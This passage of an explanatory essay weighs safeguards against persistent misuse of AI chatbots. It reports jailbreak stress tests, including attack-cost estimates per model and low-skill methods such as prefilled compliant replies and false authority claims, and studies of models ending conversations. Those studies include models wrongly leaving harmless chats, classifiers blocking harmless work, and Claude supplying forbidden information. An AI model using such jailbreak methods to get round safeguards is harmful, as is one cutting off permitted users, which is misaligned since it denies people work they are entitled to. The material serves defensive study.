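A determined organisation can get a very large number of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. Anthropic says they wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

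According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, the exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Claude normally helps with all of these, so this wasn't jailbreaking. Still, the same supply of accounts would be very useful to a jailbreaker. At 17 accounts per success, the average in the earlier example of bans after three tries, 24,000 accounts would be enough for about 1,400 successes. Anthropic published the case in February 2026, two months before it began checking some users' identities.

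AI Productivity also reports that the developers used commercial proxy services, which pass customers' requests to Claude through networks of accounts. Someone who buys access from a proxy service has no account of their own to lose. If the company bans the account carrying their requests, the reseller can move them to another. An identity check would at best reveal who opened the account. The account's history may also mix requests from many customers, which makes it harder to recognise one persistent attacker.

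### Less guarded commercial models

Switching to another company takes little more effort than opening a new account, and it can make the attack far easier, as FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four leading models showed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method:

1. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums.
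2. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.
3. The researchers first tried each attack on a small sample of harmful requests. Attacks that did well went on to the full set of 360, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.
4. Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.
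5. An attack that succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject counted as a universal jailbreak. The researchers then estimated how much an attacker would spend to find one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
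| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok at $24 for cyber attacks alone. Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

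The two models that withstood the attacks may still have weaknesses. If 0.3% of random attacks worked on a model, 1,000 of them would all fail about 5% of the time, so the researchers could give only a minimum cost for breaking these models. An attack that got answers to half the requests in a subject also wouldn't count as universal, though a criminal might need only one of those answers. When people checked 600 examples, the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures, so the success counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

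More importantly for persistence, the test left out attackers who adapt. Every attack used fixed messages, some with a scripted follow-up. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that search for a working attack by reading the model's replies, because these cost too much to run at that scale. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the $14,000 figure is a poor guide to what a patient expert would have to spend on Claude or GPT.

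A separate ranking by F5, which sells security products, also put Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last (*AI Insights August 2026*, 2026). These results are from the summer, and some of the models have since had successors. In Gray Swan's November figures for chemical weapons, a single attempt was still about four times as likely to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Neon as against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

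At FAR.AI's prices, an attacker who could use any of the four models would choose Grok, at $58, unless help from Claude or GPT was worth about $14,000 more. Better protection for Claude wouldn't change that lowest price. Bringing Grok's protection up to Gemini's level would raise it to $278, and bringing both up to the level of Claude and GPT would raise it above $14,000.

FAR.AI aimed its Minimal Standard for Safeguards at the weakest models for this reason. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. A model that meets the standard could still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

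Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals, filter inputs and outputs separately, and train models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. These defences work as well in a new chat as in an old one. But they protect only the models of developers who adopt them, and an attacker who switches to another company's model can reuse some of their skill there. Several techniques in the test worked consistently on both Grok and Gemini.

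### Open-weight models

In May 2026, two months before the leaderboard, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, cyber attacks or terrorism. Three attacks that required little skill then succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject.

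The easiest jailbreak was one that someone had posted on social media for the previous version of the model. It took about 15 minutes of effort and worked every time without any changes. The second falsely claimed authority and took about 45 minutes to develop. The third inserted the beginning of a compliant reply into the model's answer and took about 150 minutes. Each of these two worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

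Struppek and colleagues ran the attacks through DeepSeek's own API, so none of them relied on the weights being public. DeepSeek could add filters to that service or ban the accounts, but it can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded, and it can't repair those copies once someone finds a weakness. Ending conversations doesn't work on a downloaded copy either, because the person running it controls the software and the conversation history.

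Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but estimates of the gap vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind when they came out.

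Other measures show a longer gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that estimate on a comparison of the closed models with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks may be a better guide to the capabilities an attacker would get.

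A model half a year behind the best closed models is good enough for some attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on the web browser Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker who used GLM 5.3 this way wouldn't need to jailbreak a better closed model to produce the same attacks.

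### What moving costs the attacker

Safeguards on the best closed models can still delay attackers' access to new abilities. If Claude gained a dangerous ability today and its safeguards held, these estimates suggest that someone using only open-weight models might wait three to ten months for it. Defenders could use that time to find and fix weaknesses, which would make the ability less useful to an attacker, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example.

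The delay would be shorter if another closed model with the same ability was poorly protected. In July, attackers who couldn't jailbreak Claude Fable 5 could find a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro for an estimated $278, instead of waiting for open-weight models to improve. They would be worse off only to the extent that Gemini did the task less well.

Running an open-weight model can also be expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a family of models with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many attackers would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company, which might ask who they are or notice what they are doing. Smaller models avoid this problem but are usually less capable.

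Some developers also try to make the substitute less dangerous. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyber attacks from the training data. Unlike a refusal, this limits what the model knows how to do, so an attacker can't undo it just by finding the right prompt.

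Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, probably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging it. An attacker who found Kimi too limited could also switch to DeepSeek's model, which did better on Moonshot's own test. Like closing a chat, removing the material achieves less when a better substitute is freely available. It might work better in a subject such as biology, if dangerous knowledge there is easier to separate from useful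 knowledge, but Moonshot's test covered only hacking.

Moving between commercial services can expose an attacker. A new account requires an email address or a payment method, and the attacker may make a mistake with either. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal passwords or other information). At least one account was reportedly opened with an email address that also sent phishing messages. In another OpenAI case from October 2025, people using ChatGPT to develop malware posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, which helped OpenAI work out who they were.

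An attacker who tries more companies is more likely to be identified. If every service had an independent 10% chance of identifying an attacker, trying four would raise the chance to 34%. The risk falls once the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no AI company can see the requests. Driving attackers to these models may slow them down, but companies also lose a source of evidence that has helped them find attackers.

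### Whether blocks send attackers to substitutes

Attackers do use some of these substitutes. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyber attacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs. It attributed this largely to automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security professionals originally built such tools for authorised testing.

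The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. For attacks of this kind, an attacker probably loses little by using a model that is a few months behind the best closed models.

The rise isn't evidence that safeguards on closed models pushed attackers towards open ones, because cheap and capable models would attract criminals even if no chatbot had ever refused them. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC predicted that most groups, apart from the most capable states, would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Resold access may be better evidence of a barrier, because people who could easily open an account would have less reason to buy one illegally. But a reseller might also be cheaper or help customers hide who they are.

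Attackers, like many ordinary users, may use several models because each is best for a different job, so using several isn't proof of displacement. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example. A Russian operation that came back to ChatGPT used it to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models.

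In a few cases, a block seems to have changed what attackers did. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-speaking operators asked ChatGPT for help with malware and, after it blocked their direct requests, asked for coding help one step at a time. The recidivist operation returned to the service that had banned it. Both cases fit the sceptics' view that a block needn't end the attempt, though neither involves a move to a rival.

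OpenAI's threat reports may give a misleading picture of what blocked attackers usually do. OpenAI can see people who stay or return, but it normally can't see where others go when they leave for good. Its reports would therefore contain few cases of people moving to another company's model even if most blocked attackers did so. To find out how many do, companies would have to compare records to see whether people banned by one soon appeared at another. Even that would miss anyone who gave up on commercial services and ran a model privately.

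FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a refused attacker will probably try several models until they give up, attract attention or find one that works. That prediction is reasonable given the price differences, but FAR.AI tested only models and offers no data on what refused attackers do.

Timm and colleagues themselves switched models when some refused to help. While preparing the leaderboard, they wanted models to rate how harmful and how technically realistic their test requests were. Closed models frequently refused, so the researchers used three open-weight models instead. A criminal might behave differently, since the researchers had a legitimate purpose and no reason to fear getting caught.

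## Whether conversations are ended on the right people

An attacker who can easily go elsewhere loses little when a chat ends, but an innocent user may lose useful work or support. The value of ending conversations therefore depends on how often it stops an attack and how often it cuts off an innocent user.

### How often models choose to leave

In the most detailed study of models leaving conversations, Ensign and colleagues offered the exit in three ways:

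1. The model could call a tool.
2. The model could write a set phrase.
3. After each reply, the software inserted a message asking whether the model wanted to leave. It then deleted the question and the answer before the conversation went on.

In each case the researchers told the model that its choice wouldn't actually affect the conversation.

To estimate how often models would leave in ordinary use, they took real chats from WildChat, one of the collections Kireyev used, and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Three open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters wrote a new reply to every user message, given the original chat up to that point. The models chose to leave at some point in 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

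Two problems inflated these figures. The history contained another model's replies, which made models up to four times as likely to leave, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. The second problem affected only the inserted question. A model that had been translating or rephrasing text sometimes treated the question as the next text to work on. Of the 8,319 cases in which the small model Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to leave a WildChat conversation, 1,852 (22%) were misunderstandings of this kind or a similar one. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

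The top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, so it can't be used to predict how often a particular chatbot would end chats. The researchers also wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages of the kinds that had led some models to leave. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight ones. About 90% of the messages are harmful requests, so most models that could leave usually stayed even when a user asked for something harmful. But because each test is a single message, BailBench doesn't include the persistent users Anthropic's feature is meant for.

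### Chats that ended for bad reasons

Qwen left some harmless chats. It left when users correctly pointed out its mistakes, explaining in one case that it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. It also left over strong emotion, including messages in capital letters, worries about mental health and a discussion of writer's block. It left over unpleasant subjects too. Ensign and colleagues warn that leaving when someone mentions a normal bodily function could make that person feel ashamed for no reason.

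Their list of situations in which models may leave also includes medical questions, such as one from a user with a headache, nausea and blurred vision who asks what to take. A refusal could at least tell this person to see a doctor, but a model that leaves without a message gives no such advice.

Qwen 2.5 7B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But Mehta reports that some users have complained about Claude ending chats over ordinary disagreements, while stressing that these complaints aren't representative.

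People whose harmless requests a chatbot has refused are especially at risk of having their conversations ended, because they ask again, explain themselves or argue, much as attackers do. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested the effects of these responses by scripting them in conversations with several models. When the user explained a harmless purpose, the model's reply was 16.4% more useful than that model's average. Asking again in a clearly harmless way made replies 14.9% more useful, but increased their harmfulness more than twice as much as explaining did. Challenging the refusal made replies 7.1% less useful and no safer.

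A wrongly refused user may therefore need only one more message to get help, and a rule that ends chats after repeated requests could stop them from sending it. But attackers can invent a harmless purpose, so a company can't keep every chat open just because the user gives one.

### Leaving without refusing

Wrongful exits would be easier to accept if models also left during attacks that get past their refusals. The jailbreak experiment by Ensign and colleagues offers some evidence that they do. Two small Qwen models left without refusing in 0–2% of BailBench cases when there was no jailbreak, and in up to 34% when the conversation history contained one.

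The researchers also tested versions of Qwen 3 8B that other people had altered internally to stop them refusing. The rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%, though only with some versions and some methods. Together, these results suggest that what makes a model leave is partly separate from what makes it refuse, so an attacker who got past the refusals might then cause the model to end the conversation.

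This may not protect a current chatbot, for several reasons. The 34% is the highest figure from many combinations of model, jailbreak and method, and Qwen 2.5 rarely used the tool or the set phrase except after one particular jailbreak. The jailbreak prompts also came from public collections. Models sometimes left harmless role-play too, perhaps because it resembles a jailbreak, so they may have been reacting to the style of these prompts, which a gradual attack like Crescendo wouldn't share.

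With the inserted question, the model replies to the harmful request before it can end the conversation, so an attacker would already have the answer.

Neither of two later tests repeated the jailbreak experiment on a large model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reused BailBench to study the effects of a new kind of training, and the model could leave a conversation only through the inserted question. Mehta tested a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with scripted users who continued for five to eight turns whatever Claude replied. The scripts contained pressure and excuses but were not designed as jailbreaks.

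| Type of conversation | Chats Claude ended |
|---|---|
| User asks Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Persistent harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| Pointless repetition | 2 of 8 |
| Ordinary frustration | 2 of 12 |
| Verbal abuse | 0 of 16 |
| Claims of authority over Claude | 0 of 12 |
| Emotional dependency | 0 of 12 |
| User in crisis | 0 of 8 |

Claude ended half of the persistently harmful chats and few of the others, so it did distinguish between these groups. But in two of the harmful chats it supplied the forbidden information and never ended the conversation. In an ended chat that Mehta describes in detail, Claude had already been refusing for several turns. For security, these three chats are close to the reverse of the Qwen result.

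The samples are too small to give reliable error rates. Two of the 12 frustrated chats were wrongly ended, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48% if the chats were independent. The 12 chats came from only three scripts, so the uncertainty is probably greater than that.

### Why most endings could be mistakes

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate rule can end more innocent chats than attacks. Suppose that 1 chat in 10,000 is a persistent attack, and that a rule ends 90% of attacks and 0.1% of all other chats. In a million chats, the rule would end 90 of the 100 attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,900 other chats, so only about 8% of the chats it ended would be attacks.

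In general, if a is the share of chats that are attacks, s the share of attacks the rule ends and f the share of other chats it ends, the share of endings that hit an attacker is:

s·a / (s·a + f·(1 − a))

Ending all attacks instead of 90% of them would raise the result only from 8% to 9%. Wrongly ending fewer conversations helps far more, as the table shows for a rule that ends 90% of attacks.

| Other chats wrongly ended | Endings that hit an attacker, if 1 chat in 10,000 is an attack | Endings that hit an attacker, if 1 in 1,000 is |
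|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 99% |

The same calculation works with the estimates from Ensign and colleagues. A model that left 0.06% of chats, the bottom of their corrected range, would end 600 in a million. If only 100 of the million were attacks, at most one in six of the endings could involve an attacker. At the top of the range, at most one in 700 could. Some of the other endings might still be justified on welfare grounds, for example if the user was abusive.

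Small tests can't show whether a model's error rate is low enough. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* also uses 59 innocuous messages that, according to the paper, should never make a well-behaved model end the conversation. Running each message ten times gives 590 conversations. A model that wrongly ended 0.1% of such conversations would still have about a 55% chance of making no mistakes in the test.

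Claude's rules reduce the problem, because most ordinary chats never reach the point where Claude may end them. Attackers should be much more common in the chats that do. But the innocent users who reach that point are the ones who most resemble attackers. If frustrated users outnumbered persistent attackers by ten to one at that stage, then at the rates Mehta measured, about 23% of ended conversations would be with attackers.

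Whether such a figure is acceptable depends on the consequences for the user. A Claude user whose chat is ended by mistake can edit a message and carry on, so even 8% might be tolerable there, but it would be far too low to justify banning an account.

A company could penalise people only after the rule had ended two of their conversations. In the first example, if an attacker's next chat was another attack and the rule's mistakes were independent, about 99% of people who had two chats in a row ended would be attackers. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes violent scenes could set off the same rule every week and look more suspicious each time.

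### People in crisis

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to end chats with people who may harm themselves. Anthropic tells Claude not to if the user might be at imminent risk. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are asking a California court for nearly the opposite.

The Raines' original complaint already sought automatic endings, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, they ask the court to order "automatic conversation-termination when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed". They say that ChatGPT originally refused outright to talk about self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They allege that ChatGPT then discussed suicide methods with their son for months, and that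 OpenAI could have prevented his death by keeping the old refusals or by automatically ending dangerous chats and escalating them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both sides' accounts are arguments in a lawsuit, but if both are accurate on these points, repeated referrals weren't enough while the same chatbot was also discussing methods.

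Ending a chat might not have been enough either. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April 2025, so he could presumably have replaced a closed one in seconds. Besides ending chats, the complaint demands refusals that users can't get around and reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Those measures seem likely to help more than ending chats, because a firm refusal withholds the dangerous information in every chat and a report brings in someone who can help.

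Ending a conversation could also harm the user. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that when a chatbot that has acted like a therapist suddenly falls back on a scripted refusal, people can experience it as rejection, and those in severe distress may be left isolated. The argument rests largely on how users describe these moments and doesn't measure what happens to users afterwards. The scoring rules in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) count abruptly turning away from an explicit disclosure of a crisis as active harm, and offering helpline details as protective. Under these rules, closing a chat after such a disclosure without a referral would probably count as harm, but closing it with a helpline number on the screen is harder to classify.

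Keeping the chat open helps only if the replies are good. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the standing instructions in its own app, but those instructions don't automatically apply to products that other developers build on the models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, which suggests that a conversation someone has relied on for weeks may be one of the least safe.

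No study has compared what happens to people in crisis when a chatbot continues the conversation and when it ends it. For now, it seems most sensible for the chatbot to refuse information about suicide methods, keep talking and involve a person as early as possible. This would address much of the Raines' concern without cutting anyone off. A rule that ended the chat at any mention of methods would also cut off nurses, novelists and bereaved relatives.

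An attacker could pretend to be in crisis to stop Claude from ending the conversation. They would gain little, because Claude can still refuse their requests and they could have opened a new chat anyway.

### Researchers and testers

A security researcher testing a chatbot sends the same messages as an attacker, so a rule based only on the conversation can't reliably cut off attackers without also cutting off researchers. Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models exempts testing and research, but Claude usually has only the user's own account of their purpose.

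Classifiers cause similar trouble for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1, so its classifiers still block some harmless work. They wrongly block less than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5. A defender whose work falls within that margin could trigger blocks every day, and closing the chat each time would also force them to rebuild a long technical discussion.

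A company could set restrictions by user instead of by conversation. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5 in two configurations, and the one for general use has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A company that offered approved specialists a less restricted version would interrupt them less, though it would have to check who they were.

Safeguards and rules against testing also limit what outsiders can learn about wrongful endings. In some of the tests by Ensign and colleagues, a classifier blocked the model's output, so they couldn't tell whether the model would have left the conversation. Mehta kept the harmful requests and abuse fairly mild because Anthropic hadn't approved the study. As a result, public evidence is scarcest for the most dangerous requests, where a wrongful ending and a missed attack would both matter most.

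### Warnings, time-outs and second checks

A company that often can't tell whether a user is an attacker can start with a milder step than ending the chat, such as the warning Claude gives before it leaves. Suppose the rule in the first example gave a warning first, and 80% of the innocent users and 20% of the attackers then changed course. The rule would end 200 innocent chats instead of 1,000, and 72 attacks instead of 90. The share of ended chats that were attacks would rise from 8% to 26%. The 80% and 20% are invented, and nobody has published real figures. Some of the attackers who changed course might have switched to a subtler approach.

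Time-outs that get longer with repeated misconduct, like Auren's, are another way to separate the two groups. If the first block lasted one minute and each later one lasted twice as long as the last, a user with a single wrongful ending would lose a minute, while a user with ten endings would lose about 17 hours in total. The blocks would have to cover the whole account, and an attacker with many accounts could still avoid most of the delay. The nurse and the novelist would also face longer blocks unless the company offered a way to reset the count.

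A second check before each ending could also reduce mistakes, but asking the same model to confirm its decision may not be enough. When Ensign and colleagues had Qwen confirm that it wanted to leave, this caught only 3 of the 1,852 cases in which it had misunderstood the question, or 166 when it reasoned before answering. Asking Qwen separate, narrower questions, such as whether the user had just asked for a translation, worked adequately. Checks for a correct complaint or a medical question might work too, though the researchers didn't test those.

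Anthropic asks people to use its feedback buttons when Claude ends a chat unexpectedly. Those reports could show which harmless subjects lead Claude to end chats by mistake, but they would leave out anyone who opened a new chat or left without giving feedback, including people in crisis.
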